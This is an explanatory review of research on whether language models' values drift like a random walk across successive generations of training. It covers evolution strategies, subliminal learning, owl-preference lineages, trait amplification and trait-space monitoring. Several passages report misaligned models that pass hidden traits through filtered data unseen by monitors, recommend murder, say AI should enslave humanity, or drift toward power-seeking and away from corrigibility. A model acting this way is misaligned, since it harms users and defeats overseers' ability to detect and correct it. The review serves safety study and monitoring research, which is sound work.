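A more direct test tracks the weights step by step and compares their distance from the start with the distance expected of a random walk. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports this test for two ways of training a model on rewards.

Evolution strategies use no gradients. At each step the method makes N copies of the model, adds random noise to every weight of each copy, and scores the copies on the task. It standardises the scores to have mean zero and standard deviation one, and uses them to weight the noise. If εᵢ is the noise in copy i and Zᵢ its standardised score, the weights change by

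(α/N)(Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

where α sets the step size. Noise that helped gets a positive weight and noise that hurt gets a negative one.

Most directions in the space of weights hardly affect the score. Along those, Zᵢ has nothing to do with εᵢ, and the sum is pure noise. Its variance is α²/N² times the sum of the Zᵢ², which standardising fixes at N, so it equals α²/N per weight. Over n weights and T steps, the expected squared distance from the start is

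α²Tn/N

This is the random-walk law with every quantity known in advance. Standardising also keeps the steps from shrinking as the model improves, because it rescales whatever small differences in score remain.

Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B for 500 steps with 30 copies per step. The squared distance followed the predicted line, which has no adjustable parameters, with an R² of 0.994 for Qwen and 0.998 for Llama (1 is a perfect fit). The actual rate was 3.6% below the prediction for Qwen and 2.4% above it for Llama. A real random walk should fit this closely, because chance variation in the distance almost disappears with billions of nearly independent coordinates.

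Unlike most weights, the gains of the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, moved quickly at first and then levelled off. In Llama, most of these gains covered 90% of their final squared distance by about step 130, whereas a random walk would have taken 450 steps. Values under a restoring force behave this way. In the theory, this force comes from the task itself, because moving these weights too far would lower the reward.

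The other method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), is a standard form of reinforcement learning for language models. It samples several answers to each prompt (eight in these experiments) and compares each answer's reward with the group average. It then uses the gradient to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The gradient is zero along any direction that doesn't affect the probabilities of the answers, so it doesn't move the model in that direction, whereas evolution strategies keep moving the model randomly along such directions.

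Under GRPO, the squared distance levelled off within about 50 of the 79 steps, at no more than 1.12 for Qwen and 1.72 for Llama. By step 79, the squared distance under evolution strategies was about 5,200 times as large as under GRPO for Qwen and 2,900 times as large for Llama.

The levelling off is weaker evidence against a random walk than it seems, because Hoy and colleagues reduced GRPO's learning rate, which scales each step, linearly over the course of training. A pure random walk whose step size shrank linearly to zero over 79 steps would also have covered 95% of its final squared distance by step 50. The shape of GRPO's updates is better evidence that it is not a random walk. About 88% of the weights changed by less than 0.00001 under GRPO, compared with 2–4% under evolution strategies. A GRPO update of length 1.00 raised Qwen's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from about 20% to 75%,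 while evolution strategies needed an update of length 87 to do the same.

Levelling off within one run also doesn't show that anything pulls a model back across several runs. Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen on four tasks in succession, starting each run from the weights produced by the last. With GRPO, the model moved farther from its original weights with each task, reaching distances of 1.00, 1.15, 1.65 and 1.84. This sequence is closer to a series of handoffs than any single run is, but four tasks are too few to distinguish a random walk from steady movement in one direction.

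The experiment also shows when dilution fails to protect the sensitive directions. The d/n argument assumes that the total length of an update is fixed, so more weights mean less movement in each. Under evolution strategies, each weight receives noise of a fixed size, and the expected squared displacement in the d sensitive directions is α²Td/N, which doesn't depend on n. These directions still account for d/n of the total squared displacement, but that total grows in proportion to n.

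### Distance in weights and change in behaviour

The distance a model's weights moved was not enough to predict how much its behaviour changed. After the four tasks, Qwen's weights had moved 94 times as far under evolution strategies as under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues measured the change in the model's answers by KL divergence, which is zero if the model gives every answer the same probability as before. On each task, the average divergence from the original model was between 1.3 and 3.2 times as large under evolution strategies as under GRPO. For Llama, which they trained only once with each method, GRPO changed the answers to chemistry questions more than evolution strategies did (a divergence of 2.33 against 1.36).

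Most of the extra distance lies along directions that make little difference. When Hoy and colleagues blended the two trained Qwen models in various proportions, accuracy changed smoothly and never collapsed, even though the two updates were nearly perpendicular.

Evolution strategies did, however, lower Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge that was not part of the training. The score fell from 77.5% to 77.0%, 76.2%, 74.6% and 73.8% after the successive tasks, while under GRPO it ended slightly higher than it began. Each task added 100 steps of evolution strategies, so the loss grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as one would expect if damage is proportional to squared distance.

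Random errors in weights can therefore cause one-sided changes in behaviour. If earlier training has brought an ability close to a peak, movement in almost any direction lowers it. Care for strangers or a habit of refusing harmful requests might decay in the same way, if training instilled them as precisely as it did those abilities. Hoy and colleagues didn't test any such value, though, and even abilities don't always decline. Qwen's score on an instruction-following test rose by 2.2 points under evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 points under GRPO.

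Results also varied widely between repeated runs. When the researchers trained Qwen on chemistry with GRPO from three random seeds, the median shift in its answers to reading-comprehension questions was 0.04 units of divergence, but one run shifted by 4.4. Even a directed method can affect untrained behaviour unpredictably. This variation between runs resembles the copying error in the random-walk argument more closely than the path of the weights within a run does.

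### Why a random walk looks low-dimensional

Another way to test for a random walk is to count the directions that account for most of the movement. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points spreads most, then the perpendicular direction with the next largest spread, and so on. Applied to snapshots of a network's weights during training, it usually assigns most of the movement to one or two directions. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) showed that a pure random walk gives almost the same result, so this pattern does not by itself show that training follows a narrow, directed path.

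To see why, consider a walk in far more dimensions than it has steps, so that its steps are almost exactly perpendicular to each other. Let time run from 0 to 1, and choose units in which the squared distance from the start at time t is t. The positions at times s and t have in common all the steps up to the earlier time, and their other steps are perpendicular. The inner product of the two positions is therefore min(s, t). Finding the principal components then means finding functions f and numbers λ for which

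∫₀¹ min(s, t) f(s) ds = λ f(t)

Each λ is the average squared distance along one component. *Exact Response Theory based on Karhunen-Loève Expansions for Brownian Oscillators* (2026) starts from the same equation for the continuous form of a random walk. Differentiating it once gives

λ f′(t) = ∫ₜ¹ f(s) ds

and differentiating again gives λf″ = −f, so the solutions are sines and cosines. The original equation requires f(0) = 0, and the first derivative requires f′(1) = 0. This leaves f(t) = sin((k − ½)πt) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with

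λₖ = 1/((k − ½)²π²)

The largest value, λ₁, is 4/π². The total over all components is the average of t between 0 and 1, which is ½. The first component's share is therefore 8/π², or about 81%.

Analysts often centre the data first by subtracting the average position. The function f must then average to zero, which makes f′ zero at both ends. The solutions become cos(kπt), the form in *Karhunen-Loève expansions of mean-centered Wiener processes*, and λₖ becomes 1/(k²π²). The sum of the λₖ falls to 1/6, and the first component's share is 6/π², or about 61%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived this figure from discrete steps and confirmed the pattern with a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The first two components together account for 76%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein noted that earlier studies of neural networks had typically found over 80%.

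The first component accounts for so much of the variance because every later position includes the walk's early steps. A direction that combines those steps therefore accounts for much of the distance at nearly every snapshot, even though no step was biased toward it. Plots of the leading components also show smooth curves, which can easily be mistaken for deliberate turns.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then added a restoring force. In many dimensions, the walk still almost never returned to its starting point. With a pull of 1% per step, it moved outwards to about seven step lengths, where the pull balanced the noise, and then wandered at that distance. So even if a model's weights never return to their starting point, something may still be pulling them back. If the pull is weaker in some directions than in others, the directions with the weakest pull eventually dominate the principal components,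 just as the ten untested dimensions dominated the total drift in the model of partial correction.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these patterns with the training of real image classifiers. For ResNet-50, a network with about 25 million weights, the components looked like those of a random walk with a large steady drift, because the first component was larger than a pure random walk would produce. The published version of the paper, which also covers a network for handwritten digits, reports a random walk with drift in every case. A steady drift is a bias, so these training runs differ from the unbiased random walk in the argument.

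### A dominant direction in a small language model

In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) applied the same analysis to a language model with 51 million weights. Xu saved 51 checkpoints over 10,000 steps and analysed their displacement from the starting weights without centring. In each of the model's eight blocks, the first component accounted for 78–81% of the total squared displacement. Xu calls this direction the backbone and describes the path as overwhelmingly one-dimensional.

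A pure random walk would give the backbone a share of 81%. Xu doesn't compare the measured share with this baseline, and without that comparison it is weak evidence about whether training followed a track. The share stayed between 79% and 83% when Xu varied how long the sizes of past gradients affected the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. This held even in a run where learning collapsed and the weights moved more than a thousand times as far as usual. Replacing the optimiser with simpler forms of gradient descent did change the path. Between steps 600 and 2,000, the first component's share was then 100%, compared with 61.5% under the usual optimiser. Those weights moved in almost a straight line, unlike a random walk, though the model learned far less.

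Xu's second piece of evidence is that updates between successive checkpoints align with the backbone. Early in training the cosines are 0.15 to 0.32, against about 0.01 for unrelated directions. But Xu computed the backbone from those same updates. In a random walk of fifty equal steps, the cosine between a step and the first component starts at 0.2 and falls gradually to zero, so Xu's early cosines should be compared with 0.2 rather than 0.01.

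Other measurements do distinguish the training run from a random walk. The table compares Xu's figures with those for a walk of fifty equal steps. The rescaled rows use displacements that Xu shrank or stretched to the same length before the analysis. (For a long walk, those shares are 4/z², where z runs over the zeros of the Bessel function J₀.)

| Measurement | Random walk | Xu's model |
|---|---|---|
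| First component's share, without centring | 81% | 78–81% |
| First component's share, rescaled | 70% | 71–72% |
| Second component's share, rescaled | 13% | 12% |
| Largest early cosine between an update and the first component | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Cosine between the first components of early and late training | about 0 | 0.32 |
| Largest singular value of ten successive updates, relative to the next | about 1 | 2.17 |

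The first three rows don't distinguish between the two. The last three suggest that successive updates were related. Xu found a cosine of 0.32 between the main directions of the steps before and after step 4,000, which would be unrelated in a random walk. For the last row, Xu compared the observed ratio with a baseline of unrelated updates and found it was about twice as large. The walk in the table leaves out the changing learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, so the close match in the first rows is partly luck. A proper baseline would simulate a random walk with the same settings.

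The same problem arises when measuring drift in values. Suppose a researcher scores twenty generations of a model on a hundred traits and looks for principal components in the scores. One component would dominate even if every handoff added an unrelated error to every trait, and the effective dimension, computed from uncentred scores, would be about 1.5. To find out how many directions the errors take, the researcher would have to analyse the differences between successive generations instead.

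## Experiments on chains of models trained on one another

A lineage is a chain of models, each trained on data that the previous one produced. It is the closest experimental match to the series of handoffs in the random-walk argument. How much each model inherits depends on how much of the previous model's character passes into its output, which can be more than anyone could find by reading that output.

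### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning occurs when a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a small model, GPT-4.1 nano (the teacher), to love owls and then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every completion that broke the number format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model (the student) on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no comparable effect.

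Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher here was a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In another test, the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems. A filter removed the 56% of solutions that were wrong or looked misaligned. Students trained on the rest gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, and some recommended murder.

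Filtering the data passed between generations is a form of monitoring, and these results show that it can fail completely. The next generation can inherit a flaw even when an overseer has inspected the data and found nothing wrong.

The effect depends on a common origin. Students did not reliably pick up a preference from a teacher based on a different model. The one exception was the pair GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same initial weights. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then move by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's moves in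 the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this direction with the teacher's own movement is

ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

This is never negative, so for any inputs the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. If the two models start from different weights, the difference between their outputs no longer comes from Δ alone, and the guarantee does not hold.

The theorem covers a single small step, but fine-tuning takes many. Liu, Dong and colleagues studied how the effect builds up in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026). For each of the teacher's answers, they measured how much higher its log-probability is under the biased instruction than under neutral ones. The expected value of this gap is an average of KL divergences between the teacher's biased and neutral behaviour, so it is positive whenever the instruction changes the answers. For single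 examples, the correlation between the gap and the immediate effect of training was only 0.05 to 0.27. When they trained ten models for 200 steps, each on examples with a different average gap, the correlation between the average gap and the drift was 0.77 to 0.85.

Averaging over many examples would raise the correlation anyway. But the result also fits a weak push whose effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, while noise grows only with the square root of that number. So when one model trains another, inheritance is directed, even if the teacher acquired the trait by chance.

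Liu and colleagues used this finding to design a defence that penalised the student during training whenever its measured position along the trait direction left a narrow band. This cut malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%. The method makes it possible to monitor a previously unmonitored dimension, but somebody must identify the trait first.

### An owl preference over ten generations

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a trait survives repeated handoffs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 question-answer pairs whose answers all mention owls. The fine-tuned model, the first teacher, wrote 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and a filter kept only those made of digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the filtered continuations and then wrote numbers for the next copy. Vo and colleagues ran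 three such lineages for ten generations each.

The researchers asked every generation the same 20 questions, each calling for a choice of animal, and took two measurements. A keyword screen counted the answers that mentioned an owl. A probe measured how far the model's internal activity had moved from the original model's, along the direction that separates owl-loving teachers from the original. For each of the three lineages, the researchers computed this direction from the teachers of the other two.

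| Measurement | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 10, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention an owl | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% | 0% |
| Probe reading as a share of the teacher's | 1 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.27 |

The original model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers, so even a rate of 21.1% was clearly inherited. The probe readings in the table come from one of the network's later layers. At an early layer, the reading fell to 0.47 by generation ten.

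The largest loss came at the first step, the only one that replaced text about owls with numbers. Between generations one and five, each model kept on average 95.5% of its predecessor's probe reading and 86% of its rate of owl mentions. Between generations five and ten, these averages rose to 98.5% and 93%. The pull therefore weakened over the generations, unlike a constant restoring force, which would remove the same fraction each time.

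Vo and colleagues found that the probe reading at generation k was closely proportional to k^(−0.11). A curve fitted to the first seven generations predicted the readings for the next three to within 0.002. If the curve continued to hold, the reading at generation 100 would still be 0.45 times the teacher's.

Fading this slow would not stop a random walk. Suppose each handoff adds an independent error, which then shrinks in proportion to *a*^(−0.11), where *a* is the error's age in handoffs. After 100 handoffs, the variance would be about 46 times that of a single error, compared with 100 times without fading. After 1,000 handoffs, it would be about 280 times, and it would keep growing without limit. The variance would level off only if the exponent's magnitude were greater than ½.

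However, ten generations are too few to establish the long-run behaviour. A curve that levels off at about 23% fits the rate of owl mentions slightly better, but Vo and colleagues treat this levelling off as a hypothesis. Such a floor would be worse for a drifting lineage than slow fading, because part of every error would be permanent.

### When the behavioural test finds nothing

Every generation trained with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of each conversation. Without it, the students at generation ten mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but the probe reading was positive for every question. The keyword screen still worked without the prompt, since the original teachers mentioned owls in 80% of their answers.

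A positive reading does not by itself prove that a model retains anything about owls, because the students also gave positive readings along a control direction that Vo and colleagues built from two sets of questions about dolphins. Steering, which means adding a direction to a model's internal activity as it writes, gives better evidence. Vo and colleagues computed the difference between each student at generation ten and the original model, then added it to the original. Without the system prompt, the steered model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. Differences from two control lineages, neither of which had passed on a preference for owls, produced no mentions of owls. The students had therefore kept something that could produce mentions of owls, even though they never mentioned owls themselves in that setting.

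The owl preference would be an unmonitored dimension for an overseer who asked these questions only without the system prompt. The overseer would see owls in 2 of 180 answers at generation one, 1 at generation five and none at generation ten. They would see nothing to correct, even though each generation passes the preference to the next.

The linear model of tests does not fully describe these results. With the default prompt, the same questions easily revealed the trait, so whether a dimension is monitored can depend on a line of text at the top of the conversation. It may also depend on how far the values have moved. The teachers' values had moved further than their students', and the test detected the teachers' preference even without the prompt. In the linear model, a test that misses a small displacement also misses a large one in the same direction. A real test may start to detect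 drift once a random walk has gone far enough, although these teachers, unlike their students, had also learned from text about owls.

The behavioural score also did not predict what a model would pass on. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds, and all eight mentioned owls in every answer. But the share of their number sequences that survived the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The teacher with the lowest share left only 444 usable examples, and its lineage showed no lasting preference for owls. When the researchers cut another teacher's data to the same size, the rate at which that teacher's student mentioned owls fell from 37% to 4%.

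The researchers chose two of the three main seeds because those teachers produced plenty of usable sequences, so the decay rates describe lineages in which the trait was likely to survive. They also studied one harmless trait in one model, using low-rank adaptation, and they cite earlier work in which subliminal learning disappeared under full fine-tuning. The probe is limited as a safeguard because building it requires teachers known to have the trait, which a developer looking for unknown drift would not have.

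### Seven traits and three kinds of training

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits grow when models train on their predecessors' output. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They studied misalignment, sycophancy, misanthropy, hopelessness, mystical bliss, superstitious belief in luck, and pessimism about shares in Nvidia. They used a small set of examples to give a model one of these traits, then trained each new model on text from the one before. Unlike Vo and colleagues, they left signs of the trait in the data.

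Another language model scored the answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplifying if the score was at least 15 points above the first model's in any cycle from the fourth on.

When models trained on chat answers, traits usually faded or held steady. With enough data, bliss lasted for 20 cycles without growing. Traits grew only with particular amounts of data. In one setup, belief in luck grew when the researchers used 24 examples to create it but faded almost to nothing with 26. When they repeated amplifying runs with new random seeds, the trait grew in 43 of 170 repeats if they kept the model that first received it, but in only 1 of 170 if they retrained that model too.

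Training on free-form documents gave similar results, with amplification in 12 of 270 runs. In both settings, traits that grew usually made the text worse. A model with an extreme belief in luck ended up writing almost nothing but emojis, which ordinary quality checks would catch.

Preference training gave different results. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Here, the previous model wrote the preferred answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones. When each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, belief in luck and bliss grew strongly across a wide range of settings. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. Most of these models remained coherent, although their sentences became shorter.

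When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. The exception was training with a constant learning rate on a large dataset, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

In the continuing version, training towards the current model's answers and away from the original's pushes the model farther in the direction it has already moved. In the simplest description, each cycle multiplies the model's displacement from the original by 1 + k, with k positive. If k were 0.1, the displacement would grow about 117-fold in 50 cycles. A small chance error in any value would grow the same way, so unbiased errors would carry the model much farther than a random walk would.

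Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back. In this setup, training extends the most recent change, whatever it was. Both versions make the strong assumption that users always prefer the newest model's answers. A milder preference, such as one for agreeable answers, could still push one trait in the same direction at every update.

### Random seeds and the independence of errors

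The random-walk argument assumes that errors at different handoffs are independent. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) showed that an ordinary software setting can make this assumption false, though it measured the variety of a model's writing, not its values. Eight small models continued passages from Wikipedia, and at each generation a fresh copy of the original model trained on 2,100 of the continuations.

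To choose each token (a word or part of a word), the software running a language model draws a random number q for every possible token, divides the token's probability p by q, and picks the token with the highest result. A seed determines the random numbers. In vLLM, a program for running language models, giving one seeded setting to a whole batch of requests makes every request use the same numbers. A token with a small q at a certain position is then chosen in many unrelated texts at once. If the next model in the chain uses the same seed, that token gets the same small q again, and training has also made it more probable.

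Liu and Han separated the effect of sharing a seed across the batch from that of repeating it in every generation. The table gives the share of four-word sequences that were distinct after three generations. This share began at 0.98 or higher in every case.

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One shared seed, repeated every generation | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| One shared seed, changed every generation | 0.955 | 0.981 |
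| A separate seed for each request, repeated every generation | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| A separate seed for each request, never repeated | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Variety collapsed only when the seed was both shared and repeated. Liu and Han explain this with a simple model. If a word has probability p and its random number is x, it wins in a share of the texts equal to

w = exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

Training then moves p a fraction η of the way toward w. Averaged over all possible values of x, w equals p, so the word's probability follows an unbiased random walk when each generation has a new x. When x stays the same, the probability keeps moving in the same direction. For example, if p starts at 0.05, x stays at 0.1 and η is 0.5, the probability rises to 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50 over the next three generations.

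Repeating the random numbers turns a chance error into a constant bias. Reusing the same prompts or automatic grader in every generation might bias values in a similar way, since the same mistakes would recur at each handoff. Liu and Han did not test this, but the possibility is a reason to check whether errors are independent across real handoffs before assuming that they are.

With separate seeds that never repeated, five of the eight models drifted slowly. After three generations, their text was harder for another language model to predict, by a factor of between 1.3 and about 2. The other three models became incoherent. By the third generation, 93% of the texts from one of them, Granite-3.3-2B, contained long runs of symbols. Its variety score was still 0.996 because each text was a different jumble, so a developer who tracked only variety would have missed the problem.

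### Restarting from a common base

In nearly all of these experiments, each generation starts as a fresh copy of one base model, so displacement can pass from one generation to the next only through the training data. If a fresh copy acquires a share ρ of its predecessor's displacement x from the data, the restart acts like a correction that removes the fraction 1 − ρ at every handoff. In the later generations of the owl lineages, ρ was about 0.985 as measured by the probe. If ρ stayed there, the restarts would limit the variance of x to about 34 times that of a single error.

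A successor that continues from its predecessor's weights starts with the displacement x and doesn't need to learn it from the data, so ρ equals 1 unless the new training pushes x back. Experiments that restart each successor from a base model can't show whether continued training would push x back.

A few comparisons left out the restart, with mixed results.

| Training | With a restart | Continuing from the previous weights |
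|---|---|---|
| Chat answers, hopelessness (Roe and colleagues) | Grows in some settings and fades in others | Much the same |
| Documents (Roe and colleagues) | 12 of 270 runs amplify | No clear amplification in a smaller test on another model |
| Preference pairs (Roe and colleagues) | Mostly steady | Several traits grow |
| Variety of text, separate seeds (Liu and Han) | 0.999 after three generations | 0.998 after three and five generations |

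Removing the restart is evidently not enough to make traits grow, since only preference training showed a large difference. But a trait that doesn't grow may not return to its earlier level either. If training on a model's own output leaves its traits unchanged, it also leaves old errors uncorrected, which is enough for a random walk. Roe and colleagues' reassuring result about amplification is therefore compatible with small errors steadily accumulating when each model continues from the previous one.

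Developers may have another anchor in their original training data. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, reviewed published accounts of the Llama, GPT and Phi families. They concluded that developers typically reuse some old data and add new material, which increasingly includes the output of other companies' models. They analysed this process mathematically for linear regression. In the simplest case, with one model and similar datasets throughout, their formulas give the next displacement as

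x′ = α(x + error)

where α is the weight on newly generated data and the original data receive the rest. Even if α is 0.9, the variance settles at about 4.3 times that of a single error. When several models train on each other's output, they can also become more alike.

This anchor would keep a model's values from drifting only to the extent that the original data determine them. Text written by people might keep a model's honesty stable but have little influence on how it treats its own successors, a subject people have written much less about.

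These studies also barely measure the errors central to the random-walk argument, which nobody planted and which affect many values at once. Vo and colleagues and Roe and colleagues instead planted a trait and followed it. The closest measurement comes from one of Vo and colleagues' control lineages, which went through the same procedure without any training on owls. Over two generations, its probe reading stayed within one unit of the original model's, compared with about 160 units for the owl-loving teachers. That is very little drift, but the probe measured only one direction, and an error spread over thousands of directions would hardly show up in any single one.

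A more direct test would start with an ordinary model, run many lineages without restarts, and score a wide range of values at every generation. The variance between lineages should double from generation 10 to generation 20 if values follow a random walk, but level off if there is a strong enough pull. With 20 lineages, the variance estimate for any one value would typically be off by about a third, so researchers would have to combine results from many values to tell these two patterns apart.

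## Evidence that monitored and unmonitored values move together

The lineage experiments mostly followed one planted trait at a time, so they can't show whether other values moved with it. Overseers who test only honesty and deference to correction need to know whether values move together, because their tests protect an untested value, such as care for strangers, only if it tends to move with the tested ones. The simplest form of the random-walk argument assumes that values drift independently. If they instead drift in a few groups, testing one value reveals drift in the rest of its group, and retraining on that value may correct the rest too. However, evidence that values drift together doesn't show that retraining one will correct the others.

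### A dominant direction of drift

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning changed seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They used four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families.

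For each trait, they asked the model the same 30 questions under each of ten instructions, five to show the trait and five to show its opposite. The trait's direction is the difference between the model's average internal activity under the two sets of instructions, scaled to length one. During fine-tuning, they regularly ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activity had moved along each of the seven directions.

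They trained each model on four datasets (insecure code, a mixture that included some compliant answers to harmful requests, bad medical advice, and school mathematics), with three random seeds per dataset. Across the 48 runs, one combination of traits accounted for 78.6% of the variance in drift. Models that moved along it became less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. The effective dimension of the drift, measured by the participation ratio, was between 1.5 and 1.6 out of a possible seven.

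This share needs to be compared with a baseline, as with the principal components of random walks, because the seven trait directions overlap and even random changes in a model's activity would move several traits together. Nghiem and colleagues therefore simulated drift of the same size with no preferred direction. The real share exceeded the 95th percentile of the simulated shares in every model, by 16.5 to 27.9 percentage points. For the four models together, the excess was 24.1 points, so random drift could plausibly have produced a share of about 54%. The traits therefore move together more than random drift would explain, but the 78.6% share overstates the effect.

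The dominant direction hardly changed when the researchers left out any one dataset or added three new ones. But six of these seven datasets came from research on harmful training, and the random-walk argument concerns small errors that nobody intended. The mathematics data are closer to that case. In Llama and Gemma, they moved the traits in nearly the same direction as bad medical advice did, only less far, but the directions differed more in Mistral and Qwen. The main analysis also used only four datasets per model, too few to reveal many independent directions of drift.

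It is also unclear to what extent these readings measure values. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, took the same readings from Qwen3.5-9B after fine-tuning it on medical advice. Training on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading, and harmful content added a further shift about half that size. Yet the model trained on correct advice did not behave worse. Part of the common direction may therefore be a general effect of fine-tuning.

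### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that results from narrow training. Betley and colleagues, who named it in 2025, fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave dangerous advice in unrelated conversations. One model said that AI should enslave humanity. According to Kaplan, the same code had little effect when the training data presented it as educational.

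Such bundling makes values easier to monitor, but it also means that they fail together, and it doesn't slow the drift along their common direction. Suppose seven traits drift with normally distributed errors, and a trait counts as bad once it drifts more than one standard deviation in the harmful direction. If the traits drift independently, there is a 70% chance that at least one is bad, but only about one chance in 400,000 that all seven are. If they drift together perfectly, both chances are 16%, and a single accurate test would catch every bad case. Someone who thinks all seven values are indispensable should therefore prefer bundled drift, while someone who mainly fears a system with no good values left should prefer independent drift.

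Nghiem and colleagues tested how well the readings reveal emergent misalignment. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the share of misaligned answers from the readings, then applied it to 468 checkpoints from three datasets not used to fit it. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 were.

| Readings used | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
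|---|---|
| All seven traits | 1.8% |
| The dominant direction alone | 18.9% |
| Seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality | 36.9% |
| Seven random directions | 43.9% |

Movement along the dominant direction indicates most of the danger, but smaller movements in other directions also matter. Two Llama runs had moved about equally far along the dominant direction, yet one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Distinguishing the two runs required the full set of readings.

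A monitor that measured only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made the same decisions as one that measured all seven traits. This is good evidence that monitoring some values can reveal problems in others. However, the best three traits differed between models, and the problems were always of a kind that the researchers knew how to measure. If care for strangers alone had drifted, the experiment might not have detected it.

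The monitor, calibrated on runs that began with a clean model, also failed to detect misalignment in runs that began with a misaligned one. Recalibration did not reliably fix this. A long series of handoffs would create the same problem, because later successors may start from models that have already drifted.

### How training one value changes others

If values tend to drift together, correcting one helps the others only if the correction also moves them back. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how training on one value changes others. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, including giving honest feedback on creative work and being considerate toward third parties. They trained four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families on one value at a time, using DPO with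 4,000 preference pairs per value and, separately, ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. Public preference data covered only 49 of the values well enough, so the matrix of results has 49 trained values as rows and 66 tested values as columns.

Each test scenario offers a choice between two actions, and each action supports a different value. A language model judged how well the trained model's behaviour matched a value in all the scenarios involving it, and the average gives a score between 0 and 1. If training on one value changes another value's score from a to a′, the matrix entry is

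(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls

An entry of 0.5 means training closed half of the remaining gap, and −1 means the model no longer follows the value at all. For example, a rise from 0.60 to 0.70 gives 0.25, and a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 gives −0.25.

When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B with DPO, the average entry was 0.33 for the trained value and 0.18 for the others. The 0.18 appears to average the sizes of the changes, ignoring whether scores rose or fell. The raw changes in score were 0.17 and 0.10. Training moved a typical untrained value more than half as far as its target, but not always in a good direction. The lowest entry was −0.79, so one value lost most of its influence on the model's choices. As an example of harmful transfer, Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer made them more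 sycophantic and less accurate.

Because each scenario in the test sets two values against each other, a gain for one usually comes at the expense of the other. The matrix is a good measure of how training changes priorities, but it could largely miss a change that weakened every value at once, as emergent misalignment may do.

It also omits how the errors correlate, which an overseer needs to know to tell whether spillover helps. The matrix describes spillover from training, and the trait readings give a rough idea of that correlation, but the two studies used different values, models and methods.

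Overseers could at least map the spillover in advance. The matrices were very similar for models trained by the same method, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 even between Olmo and Qwen models of different sizes. The correlations between DPO and ordinary fine-tuning were only 0.58 to 0.69. A map from one model might therefore be useful for another if developers correct both by the same method.

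The names and descriptions of values can't replace such a map. The similarity between two values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured transfer between them. Similarity in the model's internal activity when it followed or violated each value had a correlation of 0.45, which still leaves most of the variation in transfer unexplained. Training one value may therefore have almost no effect on another that sounds similar to an overseer.

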